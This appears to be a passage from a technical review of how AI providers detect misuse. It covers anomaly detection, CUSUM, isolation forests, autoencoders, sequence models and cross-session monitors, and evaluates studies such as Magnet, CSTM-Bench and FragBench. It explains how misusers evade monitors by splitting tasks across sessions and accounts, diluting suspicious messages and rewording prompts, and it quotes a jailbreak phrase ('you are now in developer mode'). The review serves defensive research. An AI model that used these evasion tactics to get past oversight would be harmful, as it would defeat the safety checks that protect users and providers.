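Le and Zhang also measured how early the detectors raise an alarm. In windows of 100 log messages, DeepLog raised one after 14.3 messages on average, the earliest of five models. The models that learn to classify whole sequences took much longer. However, the five models had different false-positive rates, and a detector that flags half of all normal sequences will often raise an early alarm by chance. The study did not compare any of the models with fixed rules.

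### New accounts and legitimate bursts

For a new account, the provider has to base its forecast on the activity of similar users, which varies much more between users than it does from day to day for one user. If similar accounts average 40 requests a day with a spread of 60, a new account can make 219 requests in a day without z reaching 3.

One partial remedy is to start the CUSUM above zero, a "head start" that Lucas and Crosier studied in 1982. According to the JMP manual, this speeds up the response to a problem present from the beginning and has little effect when nothing is wrong. In the fraud example, starting S at 2 would move the alarm from day four to day two. A head start seems well suited to accounts opened for misuse, provided the borrowed forecast is reasonable.

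Predicting the next event requires far more history than forecasting a count. A user with one session a day would take 13 years to produce the 4,855 sessions that DeepLog trained on for HDFS. In practice, a provider would have to train on many users' sequences together, and the detector would then flag people for differing from other users.

Legitimate bursts of activity can cause false alarms even for accounts with a long history. Du and colleagues tested DeepLog on network security logs from a 2011 contest, and it found five of the six suspicious activities. Its only false alarm was a harmless event that logged the same message many times in a short period. The garden shop's busy night before its German launch would cause the same kind of false alarm.

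A burst can also keep the alarm on after activity returns to normal. If the 40-request account makes 200 requests on one day, its z is 20, and with k = 1 the CUSUM jumps to 19. The CUSUM then falls by only 1 on each normal day, so the alarm stays on for another 15 days unless someone resets it.

An exponentially weighted forecast errs in the opposite direction. It rises to 72 the next day, so a misuser who then made 56 requests would seem unusually inactive. The provider can limit both effects by capping how much any one day counts. If the burst affects many users at once, such as students before a deadline, the provider can also subtract the rise shared by similar accounts.

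### Misuse at normal volume

Forecasting volume will not catch misuse that leaves the volume unchanged, as the garden shop's scam did. A careful misuser can keep the volume steady by sending fewer ordinary requests to offset the fraudulent ones.

Predicting the next event does not necessarily help detect anomalies. *LogNEO* (2026), which uses the language model GPT-Neo to learn sequences of events, examined 50 of its detector's misses and 50 of its false alarms on the HDFS log dataset. About seven in ten misses were abnormal values inside ordinary events, such as a disk failure that showed up only as an odd number of data blocks. Most of the false alarms were rare but legitimate operations, such as an emergency recovery. Abnormal content inside ordinary events is a more severe problem in chat logs, where the event is nearly always "user sends a message" and anything wrong is in the message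 itself.

*From Noise to Signal* compares anomaly detection with fixed rules in a small test of 75 login scenarios, some normal and some suspicious, staged on a test network. OpenSearch's anomaly detector, which compares current activity with past activity, missed 74.5% of the suspicious scenarios, while Wazuh's rules missed 68.6%. Of the 20 borderline suspicious cases, the anomaly detector caught three and the rules caught four. With so few cases, the difference means little, and the test covered logins rather than AI prompts. But the result is a reason not to assume that a model of past behaviour will catch the subtle cases that rules miss.

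A provider can forecast more signals, such as the subject of each request or the number of files an agent opens. This gives it more chances to catch misuse but also causes more false alarms about honest users. An account that triggers a false alarm once every 740 days on one signal would trigger one about every 74 days on ten unrelated signals.

### Drift and absorbed misuse

Normal behaviour also changes permanently, for example when a shop hires two people or the provider releases a feature that everyone starts using. This is called drift, and it makes a baseline out of date.

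The obvious response is to keep updating the baseline. Du and colleagues tested this on the supercomputer logs, in which many types of entry appear only during certain periods. DeepLog trained on the first 1% of normal entries and had a false-positive rate of 40.1% on the rest. The rate fell to 1.7% when the researchers simulated a user who reported every false alarm so that DeepLog could learn from it.

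The simulated user never made a mistake, but a human reviewer at an AI company might read a warm message to a widower, find nothing wrong with it and mark the alert as false. After the update, the detector would treat such messages as normal for the account.

Automatic updating can go wrong without any reviewer. In the CUSUM example the forecast stayed at 40 throughout. Suppose the detector instead uses an exponentially weighted average with λ = 0.2 and updates it every day, fraud included:

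| Day | Requests | Forecast | z | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | 40.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 56 | 43.2 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| 3 | 56 | 45.8 | 1.28 | 1.88 |
| 4 | 56 | 47.8 | 1.02 | 1.90 |
| 5 | 56 | 49.4 | 0.82 | 1.72 |

S peaks at less than half the limit and then declines because the baseline now includes the misuse, so the alarm that would have come on day four is never raised. A misuser who raised the count by only one request a day could go much further. This forecast would never lag by more than five requests, so z would stay below about 0.6 even as the account reached 100 requests a day after two months.

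Misuse can also be in the baseline from the start. If an account has only ever been used for fraud, the detector treats fraud as normal and is most likely to flag the account if its owner starts using it honestly. Nyyssölä, Mäntylä and Wang (2026) explain in *Fast Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Methods on Software Logs* that a model without labels cannot tell faulty behaviour from rare behaviour if its training data contains anomalies. They ran 672 combinations of simple detectors, settings and datasets, and their results suggest that training on clean data can help. The results varied so much between datasets that they declined to recommend one method for all datasets.

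A little contamination may be tolerable when the baseline pools many users. When Le and Zhang mixed 1% anomalies into the HDFS training data, the F-measure of LogAnomaly, which also predicts the next event, fell only from 0.915 to 0.897. Two models that learn from labelled examples lost more than a third of their scores when the researchers mislabelled 1% of the data. The LogAnomaly result is mildly reassuring for a baseline that includes a few undetected fraudsters among thousands of customers, but much less so for one built from a single account, where misuse could be most of the data.

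The provider can protect a baseline by leaving out recent activity. A forecast that ignores the last month would stay at 40 when the fraud began, and the CUSUM would catch it on day four. But the same forecast would keep flagging honest customers for at least a month after their business grew. A provider that deletes its logs after 30 days would also have to store older daily counts separately, or it would have no data to forecast from.

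## Learning suspicious patterns from sequences of activity

Forecasting an account's activity requires a history for that account, and casual users often have very little. A provider can instead train a detector on many users' records, which lets it score an account opened that morning. *LLM4Log* describes the usual steps as cutting the log into sessions or time windows, converting each into a form the detector can process, and computing an anomaly score or a label. One day of an account's activity might become a list of four numbers: requests made, the share made at night, refusals, and customer records opened.

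The main detectors differ in the examples they need.

| Detector | What it learns | Examples needed | Can it flag misuse nobody has labelled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | How easily random cuts separate a record from the rest | Unlabelled records | Yes, if the misuse is statistically unusual |
| Autoencoder | How to compress and rebuild normal records | Records assumed to be normal | Yes, if the misuse rebuilds badly |
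| Supervised classifier | What separates confirmed misuse from normal use | Labelled records of both | Only if it resembles the labelled misuse |
| Sequence model | Which actions follow which, and how quickly | Normal sequences, or labelled ones | Depends on which of the two it trained on |

### Isolation forests

*Isolation-Based Anomaly Detection* (Liu, Ting and Zhou) uses the fact that anomalies are "few and different", so a few random cuts through the data are usually enough to separate one from everything else. To build a tree, the program takes a random sample of records, picks one feature at random, and cuts the sample in two at a random value between that feature's minimum and maximum. It repeats this on each part until every record is alone or the tree reaches a depth limit. The number of cuts needed to isolate a record is its path length, which the program averages over many trees.

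The score, which *RIFT* (2026) and many other papers build on, is

s(x) = 2^(−E(h(x)) / c(n))

where E(h(x)) is the record's average path length and c(n) is the average to expect for a sample of n records. *Anomaly Detection in Beehives* (2021), which applies the method to sensors in hives, explains how to interpret the result: a score close to 1 indicates an anomaly, and a score of 0.5 or below indicates a normal record.

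Suppose five AI agents open 10, 11, 12, 13 and 60 customer records in a day. The first cut falls at random between 10 and 60, so it has a 94% chance of landing between 13 and 60, which isolates the last agent at once. Isolating the agent that opened 12 records always takes at least two cuts, one on each side. Across all possible trees, it takes an average of 1.06 cuts to isolate the agent with 60 records and 3.48 to isolate the agent with 12. For five records c is 2.57, which gives a score of 0.75 for the agent with 60 and 0.39 for the agent with 12.

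This approach requires no labeled data and no hand-written rule about 60 records, but the score would be just as high if the agent were doing an annual audit.

Misusers who behave alike can also hide each other. If one fraudster runs 200 accounts with the same script, the accounts sit close together in the data and take many cuts to separate. Liu and colleagues address this by building each tree from a small sample. If there are 20,000 accounts, a sample of 256 will contain only two or three of the fraudster's on average, so they look rare again.

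### Autoencoders

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a record into fewer numbers and then rebuilds an approximation of the original from them. If it trains only on normal records, it learns patterns specific to normal activity, so it tends to rebuild other records poorly. The anomaly score is the reconstruction error, usually the sum or average of the squared differences between the original values and the rebuilt ones.

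Suppose honest customer-service agents open about two customer records for every request they handle. A very simple autoencoder could compress these two numbers into one by storing only the number of requests, and then double it to rebuild the number of records. These are the best reconstructions it could manage for three new days:

| Requests | Records opened | Rebuilt as | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
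| 12 | 25 | 12.4 and 24.8 | 0.2 |
| 40 | 80 | 40 and 80 | 0 |
| 12 | 54 | 24 and 48 | 180 |

The third day stands out because 12 requests and 54 records never occur together in normal use, though each count might be ordinary on its own. The second day shows the corresponding weakness, since a thief who kept to the usual ratio could take three times as much data without producing any error.

Autoencoders don't need examples of misuse, but they do need records known or assumed to be normal. In a test on data from connected industrial devices, *From Patterns to Threats* (2026) used only the 1,130,950 of its 1,553,440 training records that were labelled normal. An AI provider has no such labels for its customers, so it would have to treat every account it has not caught as normal, including those of fraudsters it has missed.

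The input can also be text. *Semantic-Aware Advanced Persistent Threat Detection Using Autoencoders on LLM-Encoded System Logs* (2026) trained an autoencoder on embeddings of normal system logs and found that activity from long-running intrusions produced much higher reconstruction errors. The same technique might detect the garden shop's switch from catalogue entries to letters for widowers, though it would also flag the owner's harmless wedding speech.

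Interaction logs are also mostly empty, which can keep an autoencoder from learning much about what users do. If an account is active for one hour a day and the log has a row for each hour, 23 of the 24 rows are zeros. The network can then achieve a low average error by predicting zero everywhere. *Signal Decomposition Reveals Structure in Insider Threat Detection under Sparse Temporal Data* (Beadles and Cain, 2026) addresses this by splitting each window of activity into two grids. One records whether anything happened in each period, and the other records how much. Errors in the amounts count only where there was activity.

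The researchers tested this on CERT r5.2, a synthetic set of office logs with 2,000 normal employees and 99 malicious ones. Activity at unexpected times was the main sign of short attacks, while the amount of activity became useful for detecting longer ones. This seems relevant to chatbots, where many users appear only occasionally. But the training data came largely from the malicious employees' own normal periods, including periods after the attack, and the researchers chose the weights for the two kinds of error that worked best on the test data. A provider watching an attack begin would have neither the later records nor the correct labels for its data, so it should expect worse results.

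### Classifiers trained on confirmed misuse

If a provider has confirmed many cases of misuse, it can train a supervised classifier on them, along with records of normal use. This is usually the best way to catch more misuse of a known kind, because the classifier learns which differences in activity indicate harm and can learn to ignore harmless ones, such as late-night work before a product launch.

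Labels for training are hard to get. *Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021), which describes Facebook's system for finding abusive accounts, lists a shortage of reliable labels among the main obstacles, along with the need for features that attackers cannot easily manipulate. Misuse is also very rare in most data. *Log2Sig* (2025), which trains a classifier to judge each day of an employee's activity, reports that only 10,328 of the 79,856,699 events in CERT r5.2 are anomalous, so a program that called every event normal would be right more than 99.98% of the time.

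A classifier's features also determine how easily a misuser can evade it. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) compared classifiers based on what social media accounts write with classifiers based on how they behave. It measured them by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen bot scores higher than a randomly chosen human. The content classifier scored 0.842 and the behaviour classifier 0.981. When the researchers replaced the bots' content features with values drawn from human accounts, the content classifier's AUC fell to 0.466, slightly worse than guessing.

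The researchers did not change the behaviour classifier's inputs, so its score of 0.981 could not have fallen. The experiment therefore shows that disguised text can defeat a content classifier, but it did not test what happens when bots disguise their timing. It also concerns bots, whose behaviour tends to be mechanical, whereas the garden shop's scammer can be detected only from his text.

A supervised classifier can flag a new kind of misuse only if that misuse shares enough features with the kinds in its training data. A classifier trained on bulk spam might catch a spam campaign on a new subject, because the volume and timing are similar, but it would be unlikely to flag a romance scam, where both differ.

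### Reading actions in order

Sequence models keep the order of events, which daily counts discard. An agent that reads a confidential file and then emails a stranger has the same daily counts as one that emails first and reads afterwards, but only the first could have sent the file's contents. Some sequence models, such as DeepLog, predict the next event, and others score or classify a whole stretch of activity.

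*User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection* (2025) trains a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, to reconstruct the action sequences of harmless users, then runs an isolation forest and two other outlier detectors on the reconstruction errors. This unsupervised approach could find misuse that nobody has labelled, but only if the misuse looks unusual.

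A language model can also classify a sequence of activity without training examples for the task. In *LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators* (2026), one model turns each window of a user's activity into risk scores (17 in the CERT r5.2 version), and a second model labels the windows as harmless or malicious, up to 20 at a time. Its instructions include the rule that a low-risk window can be malicious if high-risk ones surround it. This rule makes sense for an investigator reading an old log, but it is a problem for early detection because the label on Monday's activity may depend on what happens on Thursday.

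The best precedent from a live service is LinkedIn's abuse detection system, which Microsoft's patent *Deep learning to detect abusive sequences of user activity in online network* describes in detail. The system converts the stream of requests from a member's browser into a sequence of numbers. It identifies each request's type, such as "profile view" or "search", and replaces it with that type's frequency rank across all users, so the third most common type becomes 3. One part of the neural network detects short suspicious runs of requests. An LSTM then combines the results with the time between requests to produce an abuse score.

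LinkedIn's *Using deep learning to detect abusive sequences of member activity* (2021) confirms that the company put such a model into production. Verbus's *Using Deep Learning to Detect Abusive Sequences of Member Activity on LinkedIn* reports that the model was first used to catch logged-in accounts that were scraping members' profiles (copying them in bulk with software).

Scraping is hard for people to label because a reviewer looking at a few hundred profile views often can't tell a bot from a keen recruiter. *Preventing Abuse Using Unsupervised Outlier Detection* (Verbus, 2021), a set of workshop slides, describes how LinkedIn gets labels from an isolation forest instead. The company trains its supervised models using only the outliers the company is most confident about. In one example, real members' accounts perform about 30 actions at a constant rate, which people rarely do by hand.

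This is a clever way around the shortage of labels, but the supervised model will probably miss some of the same misuse as the forest. If the forest scores a careful scraper as normal, the scraper may be labelled an honest member in the training data. The recall figures have a similar weakness. LinkedIn estimates recall against "seed labels", which come from simple heuristics, known cases and other partial sources, so misuse absent from all of these sources doesn't count as missed.

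According to the patent, abuse also "can be caught earlier" because the model uses more of the available signal. That is plausible, but the patent gives no baseline and no measurement of how much earlier. LinkedIn's requests already come in distinct types, so the method suits an AI agent's tool calls much better than a chat log.

### Scoring an agent's whole interaction

Three studies from 2026 either examine settings closer to AI misuse or make stronger claims about fixed rules. *A Fraud-Detection-Inspired Framework for LLM Agents Security* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) borrows from payment fraud detection, where a bank judges a purchase partly by what the customer did in the preceding hour. Its detector uses the whole interaction so far to compute a risk score before an agent carries out each action.

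The score comes from XGBoost, which builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. This version has 180 trees and 42 features. The features cover the current prompt, the session's history, the proposed tool call, any outside content the agent has read, and how risk develops over the interaction (the trajectory). One trajectory feature is the share of the last three turns that used a high-risk tool. Another is whether the agent has emailed a recipient who never appears in harmless training data.

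The data are entirely synthetic. Yu and colleagues generated 12,000 interactions from templates and tested the detector on 1,200 harmless and 1,200 adversarial ones. The four types of attack each lasted two to four turns. In the simplest, the agent reads a sensitive file and then emails it to an outsider. The baselines were a keyword filter, which fired after three matches, and classifiers that used a language model's embedding of either the latest turn or the last three.

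| Detector | Precision | Recall | Attacks stopped before the unsafe act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | 1.00 | 0.25 | 68% |
| Language model, latest turn | 1.00 | 0.15 | 15% |
| Language model, last three turns | 0.99 | 0.55 | 77% |
| Tree-based detector | 0.90 | 0.66 | 92% |

Precision and recall here count every partial interaction separately, so one attack can contribute several misses and still end in a block. The last column matters most to a provider. It comes closest, of anything in the three studies, to measuring how early attacks are detected, because it separates flags that came in time from flags that came too late. It doesn't show the time to detection, or the lead time over the rules on attacks that both methods caught.

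The tree-based detector also took less time, at 4.6 milliseconds per decision compared with about 43 for the language models. The trajectory features contributed most to its performance. A version with only those 11 features had an F1 score (the F-measure) of 0.76, and removing them from the full set lowered the score from 0.81 to 0.68. However, the paper's main comparison lists the full detector at 0.76 rather than 0.81, so small differences between these scores don't mean much.

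The features seem tailored to the attacks. The paper presents the count of turns between a sensitive read and an outside email as a way to capture its read-then-email attack, and the share of recent high-risk calls as a way to capture its "staged burst" attack. The training and test data contain the same four types of attack, so the study shows that a detector can recognize known patterns spread over several turns, but doesn't test whether it would notice a new type.

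The rules in the comparison were also weak. The paper counts an interaction as adversarial if it leads to a sensitive read combined with an outside transfer of data, or to unauthorized privileged commands. A provider could write a rule that holds any outside email sent after a sensitive read. That rule might annoy honest users, but it would stop many of these attacks and would have been a fairer baseline than a keyword filter.

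False alarms would also be a serious problem in practice. If about half the partial interactions in the test came from attacks, the detector wrongly flagged roughly 7% of the harmless ones. At that rate, on a service where one in a thousand interactions is an attack, fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct. Some of the simulated attacks are also not misuse in the strict sense, because the malicious instructions can come from a document the agent reads rather than from the user.

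### Anomaly scores combined with expert judgement

*Identifying Security Platform Product Abuse with Machine Learning* claims that anomaly detection can find abuse ten times more effectively. The paper comes from CrowdStrike, which sells software that protects other companies' computers. An attacker might abuse that software by stealing a customer's login and switching off the alarms. The product is not a general AI service, and its users perform a limited set of recognizable actions, but the data come from real customers.

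The system begins with events that could help an attacker, such as dismissing a security alert. It adds information about the browser, the network address, the customer's company and any related security tickets. An isolation forest then filters out events that look normal. On past cases, it would have had to keep the most anomalous 20% of events to retain all the known abuse. Keeping 2.5% would have retained only about 40% of it.

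That is far too many events for analysts to read, and many are harmless, such as a login through a rare but legitimate corporate VPN. So the system also uses expert judgement. Investigators ranked risk factors from "somewhat good" to "extremely bad". A suspicious VPN was very bad, for example, and creating a new user was only slightly bad. The system turns these rankings into a risk score for each source of data, combines those scores with the anomaly score A into a number N between 0 and 1, and calculates the final risk:

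R = N / (1 + W(1 − A))

The company tunes the weight W. With an illustrative W of 1 and an N of 0.8, an event with an anomaly score of 0.9 gets a final risk of 0.73, while one with a score of 0.3 gets 0.47, so bad signs count for more when the event is also unusual.

The "ten times" figure is a ratio of recall on 28 known cases of abuse from a three-month period. The system caught 39% of them, or 11 cases, and the existing rules caught 4%, or 1 case. If the rules had caught one more, the ratio would have been 5.5. With so few cases, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, from 24% to 58% for the system and from 1% to 18% for the rules.

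The company also tuned the weights on the same historical data, which probably overstates the system's performance. It acknowledges this risk and explains that it had too few labelled cases to set some aside. Security tickets also supplied some of the labels and are among the system's inputs. Some of the system's advantage may therefore come from cases that somebody already suspected, where an early warning is least useful.

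A five-month trial on new data is more convincing. Investigators found 23 real cases in the 173 system alerts they reviewed, a precision of 13.3%, and 71 in the 1,925 alerts they reviewed from the rules, or 3.7%. An alert from the system was therefore 3.6 times as likely to be a real case, which would save analysts a lot of time. The rules' alerts included about three times as many real cases in total, but investigators reviewed different proportions of the two sets of alerts, so the totals can't be compared fairly.

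The rules' high-priority and critical alerts had missed 19 of the 23 cases the system found. This is good evidence that anomaly scores and expert rankings together can find abuse that a company's main rules miss. The study doesn't report whether any of the 19 was a new kind of abuse, and we can't tell which method was first to catch the cases that both found.

### Why averaging hides persistence

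A detector that scores each message separately must combine those scores into one judgement about the conversation. Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, points out that averaging them ignores persistence. If a user sends one message with a suspicion score of 0.5, the conversation's average is 0.5. If the user sends twenty such messages, the average is still 0.5, so an alarm with a threshold of 0.7 would never go off, however many more the user sent.

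Corll's alternative starts with the worst message and adds to it:

score = peak + 0.45 × (suspicious messages / all messages) + 0.15 × (categories − 1) + bonuses

The peak is the highest score of any message. The categories are types of suspicious phrase, so a user who tries three types gets an extra 0.3. The software adds 0.2 when scores rise over three or more messages in a row, and 0.7 when the user keeps sending nearly the same text. It caps the total at 1 and blocks the request at 0.7.

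This table compares the two methods for messages of a single type that each score 0.5, with no bonuses:

| Conversation | Plain average | Corll's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 message, suspicious | 0.50 | Not scored |
| 2 messages, both suspicious | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 20 messages, all suspicious | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 20 messages, 1 suspicious | 0.025 | 0.52 |
| 50 messages, 20 suspicious | 0.20 | 0.68 |

(The software requires at least two user messages by default.) The new score is an improvement because it blocks the twenty-message attack and lets through the conversation with one odd phrase. But despite its name, the formula accumulates very little, because it uses the proportion of suspicious messages and not their number. Two suspicious messages out of two get the same score as twenty out of twenty. In the last row, a user gets twenty suspicious messages past the threshold by adding thirty harmless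 ones. A CUSUM with a small enough allowance would be harder to dilute.

Corll tested the formula on 10,654 conversations. It caught 534 of 588 attacks, a recall of 90.8%, and wrongly flagged 121 of 10,066 harmless conversations, or 1.2%. Nearly all the harmless conversations were real ones from WildChat, which makes the false-positive rate more credible than one from simulated users. However, Corll kept only conversations in which every message was labeled non-toxic, and a live service would also have to handle innocent users who swear or write violent fiction.

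Corll wrote nine of the artificial attacks by hand and assembled the other 579 from sentences in WildJailbreak, a collection of prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions. The sentences fell into four of the categories the detector looks for, so high recall was partly a result of how the attacks were made. The test may also not have been fully independent. According to the paper, the final results come from conversations kept out of tuning, but the chart used to choose the 0.45 shows the same numbers of attacks and harmless conversations as the final test.

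The underlying detector is a set of fixed text patterns, such as "you are now in developer mode". It learns nothing from users' records, so the method is a fixed rule applied to a whole conversation, and Corll compares it with averaging rather than with an anomaly detector. Two other collections come close to testing unfamiliar misuse. In these, attackers used innocent wording to lead the model gradually towards harmful content or to manipulate it socially, and the formula detected none of these attacks. Corll treated them as a different problem and left them out of the main results.

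The software would miss the romance scam in the garden shop's log, as it missed similar attacks in the study, because every message would score zero and so would the total. The study also does not report how early the software raised the alarm. Corll could have recorded the first message that triggered a block, since the software scores a conversation each time a request arrives, but the results count only whether each conversation was caught. The score also resets to zero in each new conversation.

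## Combining evidence across sessions and accounts

Corll's score resets to zero in every new conversation, and the model also starts afresh, but the user remembers earlier ones. Someone can therefore get one part of a harmful project today and another tomorrow, then combine them. A monitor that judges each session separately may find nothing wrong with any of them, because many people want the individual parts for legitimate reasons and only the combination is harmful. Using several accounts makes detection harder, because the provider also has to work out which accounts are connected.

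Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, measured how splitting a harmful task across sessions affects how often models help with it. They gave nine models tasks involving phishing and incendiary weapons, and counted a run as a success if it produced at least half the items on a checklist. The success rate averaged 18.7% when the whole task came in one prompt, 26% when the parts came one at a time in a single conversation, and 37.4% when each part had its own session. Two of the nine models showed no meaningful rise.

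Monitors that read one context at a time have a similar blind spot. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, tested such a monitor on attacks carried out by AI agents. At modest false-positive rates, it caught nearly every attack split into steps within one conversation, but only about 20% of those spread over separate accounts. Brown and colleagues also cite a real case from 2025, in which attackers used Claude against about thirty targets and divided the work into small tasks that looked innocent. Anthropic identified the operation by piecing together evidence from separate sessions.

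A stateful monitor automatically keeps evidence from earlier requests, sessions or accounts and uses it to judge the current one. The main design problem is deciding what to keep, because nobody knows in advance which harmless-looking sessions will matter later.

### A running list for each user

Isak and Dressman's detector, Magnet, keeps a running list of what each user has obtained. Experts write down the harms that worry them and the parts each one requires. After each session, a language model reads the assistant's side of the conversation and marks which of these parts it contains. Magnet adds those parts to the user's list and flags the user when the list includes a large enough share of the parts of any one harm. Magnet ignores the user's side because people can claim any purpose, whereas the assistant's output shows what they received.

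Suppose a provider wanted to detect surprise parties. Its experts decide that a party has five parts: a guest list, an invitation, a cake, decorations, and a cover story for the guest of honour. The provider flags anyone who has four of them.

| Session | What the assistant produced | New part | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The wording of an invitation | Invitation | 1 of 5 |
| 2 | A spreadsheet formula | None | 1 of 5 |
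| 3 | A recipe for a birthday cake | Cake | 2 of 5 |
| 4 | A funnier invitation | None | 2 of 5 |
| 5 | A list of the friend's old classmates | Guest list | 3 of 5 |
| 6 | Ideas for balloons and lights | Decorations | 4 of 5, so Magnet flags the user |

Magnet stores each session as a row of ones and zeros. With the parts in the order given above, session 1 is 01000 and session 3 is 00100. Merging them with a bitwise OR gives 01100, because a part counts as present if any session contained it. A judge that looked at each session separately would never find more than one part at a time.

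Unlike an average, the merged list's total would not change if the user asked a thousand more spreadsheet questions. A third invitation would not change it either. The provider can also explain the flag to a reviewer, because the list shows which parts the user has obtained. Lowering the limit would give the provider an earlier warning. With a limit of three, Magnet would flag the user at session 5, but it would also flag many more people who were only baking a cake for a dinner with friends.

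But Isak and Dressman never remove marks from the list, so someone who asks for a cake recipe in January, an invitation in June and decorations in December moves closer to the limit without planning any surprise. A professional party planner would pass it within days. A provider could let old marks expire, but might then miss people who work slowly.

Magnet was compared with two other detectors on 336 scenarios, which included simulated attacks, real conversations from WildChat and failed attack runs. All three detectors used the same language model. One of the other two judged each session separately. The other searched the user's whole history for the 20 messages closest in meaning to a known harm and made a single judgement from those.

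| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% |
| The 20 most relevant messages | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% |
| Magnet | about 95% | 75.0% | 84.0% |

(Magnet's precision follows from its other two scores.) F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is closer to the lower of precision and recall than their ordinary average is, so a detector can't score well by being good at only one. The single-session judge's precision and recall average 70.4%, but its F1 is only 61.0% because the judge missed more than half the attacks.

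Most of the improvement came from looking at more than one session, and little came from keeping a list of parts. The 20-message detector already caught most of the missed attacks. Magnet's recall was three points higher, or about five more attacks if half the scenarios were attacks. Magnet did better on very repetitive histories. When Isak and Dressman copied one session's messages 25 times, its recall was 66%, compared with 43% for the 20-message detector.

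Magnet has no model of normal activity, so it is not an anomaly detector. It resembles a fixed rule applied to a long history of activity. Someone has to foresee each harm and divide it into parts, so Magnet would miss the garden shop's scammer until someone had listed the parts of a romance scam. Isak and Dressman themselves compare it with signature-based detection, in which software searches for known attacks. They had studied both harms in their test in advance. The result is therefore good evidence that a provider can recognize a known harm in scattered pieces, but they did not test Magnet on new kinds of misuse.

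The study also assumes that the misuser keeps to one user ID, and it doesn't report how many sessions passed before each flag.

### Reading the whole history, or only the unusual parts

Some language models can now read a million tokens (word fragments) at once, so a provider might skip the lists and give a model the user's entire history. Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, tested this with a benchmark, CSTM-Bench. Each scenario is a history of sessions with an AI agent that has a written policy. For example, a customer-support agent may answer questions about orders but must not reveal internal systems. The benchmark contains 26 attacks, 14 ordinary harmless histories and 14 harmless histories that resemble attacks.

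Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged every scenario, reading either one session at a time, the full history in order, or a memory of up to 50 of the most unusual messages. Azarafrooz ran the test on two versions of the attacks. For the second version, another model reworded the sessions that Claude had flagged when reading one session at a time, so that fewer of them looked suspicious on their own.

| What the judge read | Attacks caught, first version (of 26) | Attacks caught, reworded version (of 26) | False alarms on harmless lookalikes (of 14) |
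|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 26 | 14 | 9 |
| The full history | 23 | 13 | 7 |
| The small memory | 25 | 19 | 3 |

In the first version, the single-session judge caught all 26 attacks even though each was spread over many sessions. This was partly because it flagged too much, including nine of the 14 lookalikes and three of the ordinary histories.

The judge did surprisingly badly when it read the full history. In the reworded version, it missed six attacks that the single-session judge caught, even though it had strictly more information and the longest input filled less than 15% of the model's capacity. Azarafrooz attributes this to dilution, in which a few suspicious messages among dozens of ordinary ones look like routine work with the occasional oddity. That seems plausible. Averaging caused the same problem for Corll, although here the judge was a language model that had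 not been told to average.

The small memory is the part of this study closest to anomaly detection. For each agent's policy, a language model wrote examples of acceptable requests, and the program turned them into embeddings. It then gave each new message x a score for how far it lay from those examples:

s(x) = ½ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

μ is the average embedding of the acceptable examples, and Σ describes how much they vary and in which directions. The formula extends a z-score to many numbers. If an embedding had only one number, s would be half the square of z. The program adds a message to the memory only if its s is higher than that of about 90% of the acceptable examples, and when the memory is full, it merges the most similar entries.

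So the anomaly score is used to choose what the judge reads, not to decide who is misusing the agent. This may be a better use of the score, because a false alarm at this stage only gives the provider a few more lines to read and doesn't affect the user. The baseline is also unusual, since it consists of invented requests rather than anyone's past activity. It would work for a new account, provided that the agent's purpose is narrow enough for a model to generate typical requests, which isn't the case for a general chatbot.

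The small memory's lead over the full history is smaller for the attacks that matter most here, those that require evidence from several sessions. Of the 12 reworded attacks in this group, all missed by the single-session judge, the small memory revealed six and the full history five. Nearly all of the memory's lead came from the 14 attacks that the single-session judge had already caught, of which the memory revealed 13 and the full history eight.

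It is also unclear why the memory helped. The attack histories in the first version had at most 40 messages, so the 50-message memory should never have filled up. The benefit must have come from leaving out ordinary messages or from the different instructions the judge received with the memory. Azarafrooz lists separating the two as an open question. All the data are synthetic, Claude models did all the judging and rewording, and Azarafrooz asks readers to treat every number as directional because the scenarios are so few. The verdicts cover whole histories, so they don't show how early a provider could have stepped in.

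### Connecting events in a graph

A provider can also look for links between sessions, such as two sessions that use the same file. *FragBench* (Mehta, Selvanayagam and colleagues, 2026) tests this approach using 24 real cyber campaigns described in reports by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others. In 13 of the campaigns, there was direct evidence that the attackers used a language model. The researchers recreated each campaign as a series of separate requests with no shared conversation, made 100 variations of each, and ran them in a sealed test environment.

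One detector represents logged activity as a graph, in which each point is one use of a tool, such as opening a file. A line joins two uses if they happened one after the other in a session, involve the same file or web address, or have similar contents. A graph neural network then scores each point using its own features and those of the points connected to it, so an ordinary-looking action can receive a high score because of its connections.

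The four graph networks distinguished attack events from harmless ones with overall F1 scores between 0.94 and 0.96. Mehta and colleagues compare this with a safety judge that reads single prompts and does little better than chance on the same data. But they had reworded the requests until that judge accepted them, so it was bound to fail, and the comparison is less meaningful than it sounds.

The comparison with three standard classifiers, which scored between 0.88 and 0.91, is more informative. Such classifiers normally score each record from its own features, without following links between records. If they did so here, most of the signal was in the individual events, and connecting them added only a few points. The classifiers may have scored this well partly because the harmless data were too easy to recognize. The attacks came from real runs in the test environment, whereas a language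 model wrote the harmless records directly in the same format. In an early version, the harmless sequences were so short that a detector could tell them from attacks almost trivially. Mehta and colleagues corrected this and several other differences, but acknowledge that others may remain.

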